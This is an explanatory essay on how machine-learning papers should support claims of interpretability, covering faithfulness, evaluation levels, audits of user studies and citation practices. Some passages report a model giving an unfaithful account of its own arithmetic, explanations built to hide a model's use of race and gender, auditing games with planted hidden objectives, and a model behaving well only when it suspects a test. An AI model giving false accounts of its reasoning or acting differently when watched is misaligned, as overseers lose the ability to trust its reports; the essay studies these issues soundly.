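# How papers should substantiate claims that a system is interpretable

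## What does a paper claim when it calls its system interpretable?

Papers on machine learning often call their systems interpretable. In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The result is a model, which takes an input, such as a chest scan or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. Many of the most capable models are neural networks, which compute their output from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a checklist. Calling a system interpretable means, roughly, that people can still understand it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) similarly defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in words they can understand.

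That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which human must understand the system or what they must understand about it. A reader who doubts that a system is interpretable therefore cannot name a result that would refute the claim. Before the claim can be tested, the author has to specify who is to understand, which aspect of the system, how well, and for what purpose. Some recent definitions call for these details. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, defines the interpretability of a model as the degree to which an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question. Anyone using this definition still has to specify the observer, the degree and the question.

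*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles that people can have around a system. Suppose a model helps judges with bail decisions by predicting whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. A software company creates the system, and the judge both operates it and acts on its output. The defendant is subject to the decision, earlier defendants supplied the data, and the defendant's lawyers examine the system on appeal. A chart that lets an engineer find a bug may mean nothing to the defendant. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. For example, a loan applicant wants to know what would lower their risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who knows this will game the score. The phrase "interpretable to users" therefore only partly identifies who is supposed to understand the system.

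Which aspect of the system people understand matters just as much. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish understanding why a system reached one decision (local) from understanding the patterns it follows in general (global). A judge may understand why a model rated one defendant as risky without knowing whether it tends to penalise young defendants.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) makes "how well" precise. It defines a function as interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from the same input in their own terms, always arrives at the same output as the function. If the two agree on only some inputs, the function is partly interpretable to that user, so interpretability comes in degrees. Nobody can check every input, since even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. A paper can only test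 a sample and report how often people matched the function's output, so in practice "how well" means the rate of matches on that sample.

The required rate depends on the purpose. A doctor at a bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist studying a large data set may have hours or days, so the same explanation could be useful to the scientist and useless to the doctor. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) asks interpretability papers to name a goal, an audience and the action that their findings make possible, then to carry out that action and show its effects. It also defends exploratory work with no immediate use. One of its examples is an early account of certain network layers as a kind of memory, which later motivated methods for editing what a model knows. A paper can therefore give its purpose as helping researchers form hypotheses,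 but meeting that purpose doesn't justify a claim that the system is interpretable to doctors.

With all four blanks filled, the claim about the bail model might read: "After ten minutes of instruction, judges can say, in at least eight cases out of ten, which single change to a defendant's record would reverse the rating, and can use this to explain a refusal of bail." The figures are illustrative. An experiment could disprove a claim like this, unlike the claim that "our system is interpretable".

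### One word, several properties

Authors have long called their systems interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically, absent further explanation", assuming what they ought to show. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested that the word has no settled meaning and the claims only look scientific, rather than that everyone shares a definition nobody has written down. Barbiero and colleagues still found no agreed definition in 2025, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a field with "pervasive terminological ambiguity".

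Lipton also listed what authors had meant by interpretability, which is probably the more useful part of the paper. Some meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, which covered three different things. Simulatability means that a person can take an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned) and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part of the model has a meaning by itself. For example, one branching point in a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can prove that training settles on a single solution.

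A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model with ten thousand inputs is still algorithmically transparent, though nobody could work through it by hand. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a part with an obvious meaning can mislead. The weight that links flu vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The claim "linear models are interpretable" is therefore true for some of these properties and false for others, though many readers would accept it without question.

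Other authors meant a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's behaviour without changing the model. Lipton's examples include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned and comparisons with similar cases. A common form is the feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input, such as a defendant's age or prior arrests, contributed to the output. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, whose structure people are meant to read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a simple point system. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) calls these glass-box models, and Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for them.

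If a system is a rule list, the paper mainly has to show that people can follow the rules, since those rules make the predictions. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly, so the paper also has to show that the explanation is accurate.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model. Papers often conflate the two. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever be found, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They would also verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

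Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report by the AI company on the inner workings of its language model Claude, contains a small example of an explanation that convinces and is false. The researchers looked at what happens inside the model when it adds 36 and 59. They found paths that run side by side: one estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got there, Claude describes the schoolbook method, in which one carries the 1. The account is clear, the sum is correct, and a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong with it. It just isn't how the model got the answer, as far as the researchers could see. (Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so their own picture is incomplete.)

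The stakes are higher in bail decisions than in that sum. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) measured how a misleading explanation can affect trust in a bail model. They built a model that used race and gender, which the law students they had surveyed thought such a model should ignore. They then explained it with if-then rules that replaced race and gender with earlier jail terms and missed court dates. On new cases, these rules gave the same prediction as the model 98.2% of the time. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the rules that left out race and gender. With about ten people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large.

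The trick works because other facts in a record can stand in for race. In the simplest version, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal. A model that outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0 and an explanation that outputs 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0 agree on every case, but the explanation names the wrong input. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this agreement fidelity, but other authors use that word for faithfulness, so readers who see "high fidelity" in a paper have to check what the authors measured.

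Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not help here, because their ratings measure plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if these people already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. In the *Communications of the ACM* version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton wrote that the literature "has dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they prefer. Avoiding the issue has become more tempting now that language models write fluent justifications on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that people often find these justifications persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

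### Matching the test to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests of interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task with the system. If a paper offers a system for diagnosing a particular disease, the researchers have doctors who diagnose that disease use it, and measure, for instance, whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence available for a practical claim, and it takes the most time and money.

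Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can replace specialists. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. The right answer is whatever the model would do, even when the model is mistaken. A researcher could use an abstract task to test which kind of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, without running the study in a hospital.

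Functional evaluation uses no human participants. Instead, the researcher chooses a property that a computer can score as a proxy for understanding. A paper might show that its method produces sparser models (ones that use fewer inputs) than rival methods do. This costs less than a human study, and it is sound if someone has already shown with human participants that sparser models of this kind are easier to understand. Without that evidence, measuring sparsity does not show that the models are more interpretable.

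Doshi-Velez and Kim draw a rule from these levels: "The claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." A paper that promises help with a particular application needs a test in that application, or at least a human experiment on a closely related task. A paper that offers a better way to fit an accepted class of models needs only functional evaluation. The rule sensibly does not rank the levels, because a faster algorithm for fitting small decision trees does not need a trial with doctors. It does rule out a mismatch that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues describe as typical, in which researchers intend explanations for a person with a specific goal, such as auditing a model, but evaluate them with abstract metrics in generic settings.

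The three levels leave a gap, though, because an explanation can help people without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their task as a result, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. A successful application-grounded study of that system would be good evidence that it helps users, but no evidence that its explanations are faithful.

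Claims about the parts inside a network can also go further than the evidence. In *Position*, a paper on causal evidence in interpretability research, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations of one layer (the numbers it computes for a given input), they have shown that the activations contain information about refusal. To claim that the layer influences refusal, they have to change those activations and see the refusals change. Even then, the result covers only the conditions they tested and does not establish that they have found the mechanism of refusal.

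Four claims that are easy to blur together under the word "interpretable" therefore call for different evidence:

| Claim | Kind of evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| People can predict the model | Forward simulation by the stated audience on new inputs |
| The explanation is faithful | Tests of the explanation against the model itself, without human ratings |
| This component does X | Interventions on the component that change X as predicted |
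| The explanation helps users decide | Application-grounded evaluation of decisions with and without it |

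## How often do papers test the claim?

Several teams have counted how many papers on explainable or interpretable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) put the share at 0.7% in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Other teams found 11% or 22%. Fields differ in how much they test, but much of the gap between these figures comes from how each team found its papers and what it counted as a test.

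### The 0.7% figure

Suh and colleagues spent three months with a librarian building a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers. It returned 18,254 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". A narrower search kept the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". The team read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 evaluated their explanations with people in some way and 109 did not. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

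Of the 109 papers without a human evaluation, some said that their system was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Some proposed a framework, or even a method for evaluating explanations, without testing it on people. Others only trained their system on data from people or compared its explanations with labels that people wrote. Such a comparison can show that an explanation resembles what a person would have said, but not that a reader can use it to predict what the model will do. Many papers also implied that their explanations were obviously clear because they were short or in plain language.

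The team read the 237 papers, so the finding that 54% of them had a human evaluation is fairly solid. The 0.7% is much less reliable, because it counts the other 18,001 papers as untested and nobody read them. Their titles and abstracts lacked the right phrase, but a paper may well describe its experiment only in the main text. The search could also miss experiments mentioned in the abstract. It looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study", so it would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 radiologists" and used none of the other phrases.

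The 18,254 papers also include some that make no claim about people's understanding. Suh and colleagues concede that scientists sometimes use explanations to discover a principle in their data, which other experts can then check directly. They believe such papers are a small minority but did not count them. When they removed about 6% of the full set, the same fraction they had found to be off-topic among the 253, the result was still roughly 0.7%. That correction is probably too small, since papers that mention human evaluation are more likely than the rest to be about explaining a model to someone.

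Their main reply to doubts about the search is that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%, but the error could be larger than that. If 22% of the 18,254 papers had run user studies, the rate that another team found at leading conferences, there would be about 4,000, 31 times as many as the search found. The 0.7% is therefore best read as a minimum, meaning that at least 128 of these papers evaluated their explanations with people.

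The paper also says that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide evidence from people. That doesn't follow, because all 128 papers did mention humans. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%. The 54% they found probably overstates the rate in the field, because the team selected papers that mentioned human testing.

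### Audits that looked beyond the abstract

The scoring rule that Suh's team used came from a much smaller audit. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. As evidence, they went through the 23 papers on the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI. They judged 17 to be on topic, three of which were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Of the other 14, four based their evaluation on data from human behaviour. (Suh's team writes that none of the 23 papers did any empirical testing, but the table in the original paper contradicts this.)

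Fourteen papers are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and Miller and colleagues called their survey "merely illustrative". They also didn't call for an experiment with people in every paper, and they accepted proxy tests as valid, especially for methods in early development. Citing their paper doesn't seem to have made authors much more likely to run a study with people. Of the 253 papers that Suh's team collected, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, and five of those had no human evaluation.

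Nauta, Trienes and colleagues carried out a larger audit by hand in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). They searched the titles of papers at 12 leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. About 58% measured the quality of their explanations quantitatively, 22% ran a user study, and some did both. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers.

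The share of papers with only anecdotes fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. An earlier review, which Nauta and colleagues cite, found any evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017. Testing has probably become more common since then, although the choice of conferences may explain part of the difference. The 58% figure also needs care, because a quantitative evaluation can measure the wrong thing. Seventy-three papers measured just one property of their explanations, and this was often agreement with what people already believed, which is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

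The main source for more recent work is Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They collected 617 explainability papers from six editions of the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, held between 2023 and 2025. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed to have run a user study, and 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability.

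To check the language model, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few questions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A 12% error rate could badly distort a figure as low as 11%. But whether a paper reports a user study is one of the easier questions to answer, and the figure varied only from about 9% to 11% across the six conferences. The 56% is harder to interpret because Moshkovitz and colleagues asked only whether a paper claimed to test faithfulness, not whether its test could measure it.

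Even in medicine, where the intended users are often the researchers' own colleagues, many papers report no validation of their explanations. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, read the full texts of 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to scans such as mammograms and CT images. Of these, 193 (52%) reported some validation of the explanations and 178 reported none. The validation relied mainly on experts or users in 104 studies (28% of all studies). Another 74 combined several kinds of validation, usually including expert feedback.

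These figures are generous because the reviewers excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially and counted some expert feedback that the original authors had not called validation. The feedback mostly concerned whether an explanation matched clinicians' reasoning. A heatmap that highlighted the tumour would pass this test even if the model had relied on something else in the scan. Ten studies used quantitative measures instead, but Fotopoulos and colleagues note that most of these measures assessed the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

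### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Papers in the count | What counted as a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, full search | 18,254 papers, most of them unread | Any human evaluation that the narrower search could find | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues, papers read | 237 papers with a phrase about human testing | Any human evaluation | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | 14 papers from a workshop reading list | Evaluation with data on human behaviour | 4 of 14 |
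| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers introducing a method | A user study | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 conference papers on explainability | A claim to have run a user study | 11% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 studies of cancer imaging | Any validation of the explanations | 52% |

The choice of conferences explains the fall from 22% to 11% at least as well as the possibility that researchers now test less with people than they did before 2020. The older sample included conferences on computer vision and language processing. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two such conferences in 2025, CVPR and ACL, about 19% and 20% claimed a user study. These figures are close to the earlier 22%, so there is no good evidence of either a decline or an improvement. Neither audit covered conferences on human-computer interaction, where user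 studies are more common.

The cancer-imaging figure is higher partly because a study could count without involving any people, for example by checking its explanations against medical knowledge. Within the field, about three quarters of the ultrasound and mammography studies reported some validation, compared with fewer than half of those on CT and MRI scans.

Probably eight or nine in ten explainability papers at the leading machine learning conferences report no test with people. The audits don't show how many should have reported one, because none of them recorded whether each paper's claim required human evidence. A paper whose claim needs only functional evaluation is counted as one more paper without a user study, while a paper claiming that its system will help doctors counts as tested if a few students were asked for their opinion. In some of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues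 accepted, participants were asked little more than whether they found the system explainable, yes or no.

A better audit would record each paper's claim first and then look for matching evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) does this for claims about a model's internals, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) examines how researchers design the user studies they do run.

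### What practitioners do, and a checklist for papers

People who use explanation methods in their own projects don't test much more than researchers do in published papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They left out nine who had used only models that are interpretable by design and analysed the other 34, most of whom worked in universities. Fifteen of the 34 said they had checked that their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, 12 by using a quantitative metric and four by running a user study. Eight said they had not checked, and five of those assumed their explanations were correct because these fitted their expectations.

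Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Both can be true, because an explanation can prompt a useful idea without being accurate. But a user who cannot check an explanation will also find it hard to judge whether it helped, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. Sixteen respondents had picked a method partly because it was popular, which may not be a good guide to quality, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it.

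Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions to ask of any paper on explainability:

1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, for whom and for what use? A paper that promises the smallest change to an application that would reverse a refusal passes. One that promises "human-understandable concepts" without saying what a concept is does not.
2. Could some experiment refute its main claim?
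3. Does it test whether its explanations are faithful, with a test that suits its stated aim? Showing a picture of the explanation is not enough.
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. Does it evaluate the explanations in the intended setting, with the people who would use them? If this is impossible, the paper can use an automatic measure, provided that someone has shown that the measure predicts how well people do at the task.

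The authors say that each of these is achievable, although perhaps no single paper meets all five. Not every paper needs to. The first two apply to any interpretability claim. The last two make sense for a paper that promises practical help, but would be a poor standard for basic research on how neural networks work, which the authors say is not the main target of their criticism.

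## Is it enough to cite an interpretability method that the paper did not use?

Citing an interpretability method that the paper did not use is usually not enough. The citation can show what the method achieved on another system, but not that it works on the system in the paper. Showing that requires applying the method to that system.

Authors offer this kind of support by writing that methods such as SHAP or sparse autoencoders can be applied to their model, that their architecture belongs to a class that others call interpretable, or that researchers have already solved the problem of opaque models.

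### "Methods such as SHAP can be applied"

SHAP and LIME are widely used feature-attribution methods. For a single prediction, SHAP scores each input by how much the prediction changes, on average, when the model gets to use that input. LIME varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Both need only the model's inputs and outputs, so people can run them on almost any model, including the most opaque ones. Saying that SHAP can be applied to a system therefore does not show that the system is interpretable.

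A sensible-looking result would not show that the system is interpretable either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

Saying that sparse autoencoders "can be applied" to a model also leaves out a lot of work that still has to be done. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Somebody has to train one for the model in question, describe what its features represent, and check that the descriptions are right.

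Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, looked at how often authors call a model explainable just because they ran an explanation method on it. They searched for papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical problem, used a word such as "explainable", and referred to SHAP or LIME. Mainali then read the full text of the 281 that were freely available. Sixty were surveys, frameworks or tutorials. Another 34 mentioned explainability without using any explanation method, which is close to the practice at issue here. The review excluded them without recording how many claimed that their own system was explainable, so it doesn't give a rate for this practice.

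That left 187 papers whose authors used an explanation method and described their model as explainable or interpretable. In 152 of them (81%), the authors did not evaluate the explanations, even though a case study or a simple computation would have counted as an evaluation.

Of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method, 16 (33%) evaluated it. Of the 138 that used SHAP, LIME or both off the shelf, only 19 (14%) evaluated the explanations. Authors who borrowed a method were less than half as likely to test it as authors who invented one, probably because they took its publication as proof that it worked. The sample was limited to open-access papers that referred to SHAP or LIME, and only one person read them. But the difference is large, and it suggests that authors often cite a well-known method instead of testing it, even when they have run it.

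The missing tests matter because methods taken from other work sometimes fail. Mainali and Weber describe a study of breast tumour classification in which human experts evaluated explanations from SHAP, LIME and a third method, and none of the three was helpful.

### "Our architecture is interpretable"

Authors who use a decision tree or a linear model often cite earlier work that calls such models interpretable. The citation is evidence if the earlier authors tested whether people could follow trees of a similar size, but if they only called trees interpretable, it just shows that other people use the word in the same way.

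Repeated citation can make a guess look like an established fact. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) gives an example from another part of machine learning. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a neural network during training, which often speeds up training. Its inventors suggested that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. They never specified how to measure this change, and later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong. Other authors nevertheless cited the explanation and described internal covariate shift as a "well-known" problem.

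The claim "linear models are interpretable" can spread in the same way. A reader can check it by opening the cited paper and looking for the experiment. If that paper only cites another one, the reader has to follow the citations until one leads to an experiment or there are no more to follow.

### "The field has solved the black-box problem"

The broadest version of the claim refers to no particular method. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made it in its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a UK House of Lords committee inquiry. The firm wrote that people who want safety guidelines for AI often call the models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

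*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of AI, traces the sentence to a 2023 briefing for the US president. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack later called it "clearly incorrect" and admitted he hadn't proofread it. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and also conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. The book is by campaigners with a view to defend, but Carmack and Casado made these concessions despite being on the other side.

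In the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk, Casado had complained that people who predict human extinction offer "minimal or no data to substantiate their claims". The sentence about black boxes has the same fault. It doesn't name the advances, the models they applied to or the people who could now understand those models, so a reader can't look them up. The conclusion about integrity wouldn't follow even if the premise were true, because a method for seeing inside a model could reveal a serious flaw, and it would reveal nothing about models that nobody had examined.

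Interpretability research has advanced since then, but the sentence is still not true. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work", although recent breakthroughs had convinced Amodei that they had a real chance of learning how. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that neural networks may be much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. One example was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. It had looked like a hopeless mixture of concepts, but Cammarata found that it responded to a V shape common to both.

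Other researchers disagree with Cammarata. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also disputes the claim. Even if Cammarata turns out to be right, authors could not cite the post as evidence that they understand their own model, because somebody would still have to examine that model's neurons.

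### A test of whether past success carries over

A citation is more persuasive when the method has a record of success. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a record carries over to a new task. They chose three tools that read a language model's activations and had helped in earlier experiments: a sparse autoencoder whose features came with short descriptions; an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text.

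The earlier successes came from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a secret, such as a hidden objective or a word it must not reveal. They do this through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples. An AI agent then tries to uncover the secret. Agents with these tools had done better than agents without them.

Karvonen and colleagues also studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, "max", then adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the two numbers were renamed "a" and "b" and the rest of the program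 was unchanged, it made the mistake in only one of 30, which shows that the names had caused the error.

The team built an automated system called CHIVE to find and investigate such cases. It worked as follows:

1. The target model answered about 4,700 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and flagged unexpected behaviour.
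3. Opus then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each flagged case. In each one it edited the prompt, collected new answers and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.
4. A judge, also an AI model, scored how well the experiments supported the proposed cause, and the team kept only the cases with high scores.

The team used the experiments to produce claims known to be true or false. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The team counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were not easy to spot, because Opus had thought those edits promising enough to try. After removing claims with vague causes, results that did not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, the team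 had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, then simulated someone trying to understand the target model. It read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have largely revealed the answer.

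The team scored these predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. They repeated the Gemma test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions:

| Model making the predictions | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
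|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Allowing more queries, or showing Opus more of the activations at once, made no clear difference. The team also had another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

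Without the table's first column, the score of 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder would have looked like a success, and authors could have cited it as one.

The tools did affect the predictions. Access to the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards the view that the edit would make no difference. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tool's descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but Opus could already see those in the conversation. It lacked the connection between them, which the descriptions stated for only 3 of the 479 true claims that the team examined.

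Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predicting model attributed the name to the streamer's fame and predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, it had traced the name to the default setting.

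The task had changed, and an unfamiliar target model can't explain these results because each tool had a version built for the model it was reading. In an auditing game, the fine-tuning tends to leave something out of place that the auditor can search for, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. When a model misreads "max" and "min", the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out. Authors who had cited the auditing games as evidence that these tools explain ordinary behaviour would have been wrong about this task, even though the results they cited were sound.

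Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits of their study. They tested only tools that read activations, not methods that change them. Some claims may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the best achievable score is unknown. Most importantly, they studied behaviour whose cause can be revealed by editing the prompt, whereas people most want interpretability tools for cases where no such edit exists. For example, a model might behave well only because it suspects a test, without ever writing this down. It would be hard to check this by editing the prompt, because researchers would need a scenario that convinced the model it could really kill someone. More sophisticated behaviour may also leave clearer traces in the activations.

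These are good reasons not to treat the result as a verdict on interpretability research, but they don't show that the tools work in harder cases, where they are more difficult to check. In a post about the study, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the team concludes that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now. One author comments that the test was fair and the tools could have helped, although the author had most expected them to help in a different setting.

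The team also re-examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. The team described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for their five best guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a cited success is weak evidence for a tool if a model could have guessed the same cause without it.

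### When a citation is enough

Requiring every paper to repeat experiments that others have done well would be wasteful. In four situations, a citation can provide much or all of the evidence that a system is interpretable.

The clearest is a theorem whose conditions the system meets. Suppose a model computes its score as

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the inputs and b and the w's are fixed numbers. If x₁ rises by d and the other inputs stay the same, the score rises by exactly w₁d. This holds for every model of this form, so the authors don't need an experiment to establish it. They do need to check that the model has this form in the inputs that people see. If a neural network first turns a chest scan into 200 numbers and a linear formula then adds those up, the theorem describes the effect of the 200 numbers and leaves the scan unexplained. The theorem also doesn't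 show that a doctor can work with 200 weights.

A citation can also support claims about a component that a paper reuses unchanged. If a hospital builds a published risk score into a larger system, the earlier evidence about the score still applies, although the rest of the system may override the score's output. The same goes for a public sparse autoencoder used with the exact model it was trained on. The earlier evidence applies less well if that model is trained further. Karvonen and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, explanations collected from the original increasingly describe a different model.

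A citation can be enough when other researchers have already tested the same class of model with similar people on a similar task. For example, if one study found that nurses could reliably work out the results of a ten-line scoring sheet, a paper presenting another ten-line sheet for nurses can reasonably cite that study instead of repeating the test.

Some authors claim only that inspection is possible. They might publish their model's parameters and mention that a suitable sparse autoencoder exists. They can support this claim about access by showing that the files are available and that the tool runs. It is a problem, though, if they write "researchers can inspect this model" in the discussion but "an interpretable model" in the abstract.

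### What has to match

A citation is enough in these cases because little that matters has changed since the earlier study. Such a study typically shows that a method helped certain people with a certain task on a certain model. Authors who rely on it should show that their own users, task, model type, model size and training data match the study's, or explain why a difference doesn't matter.

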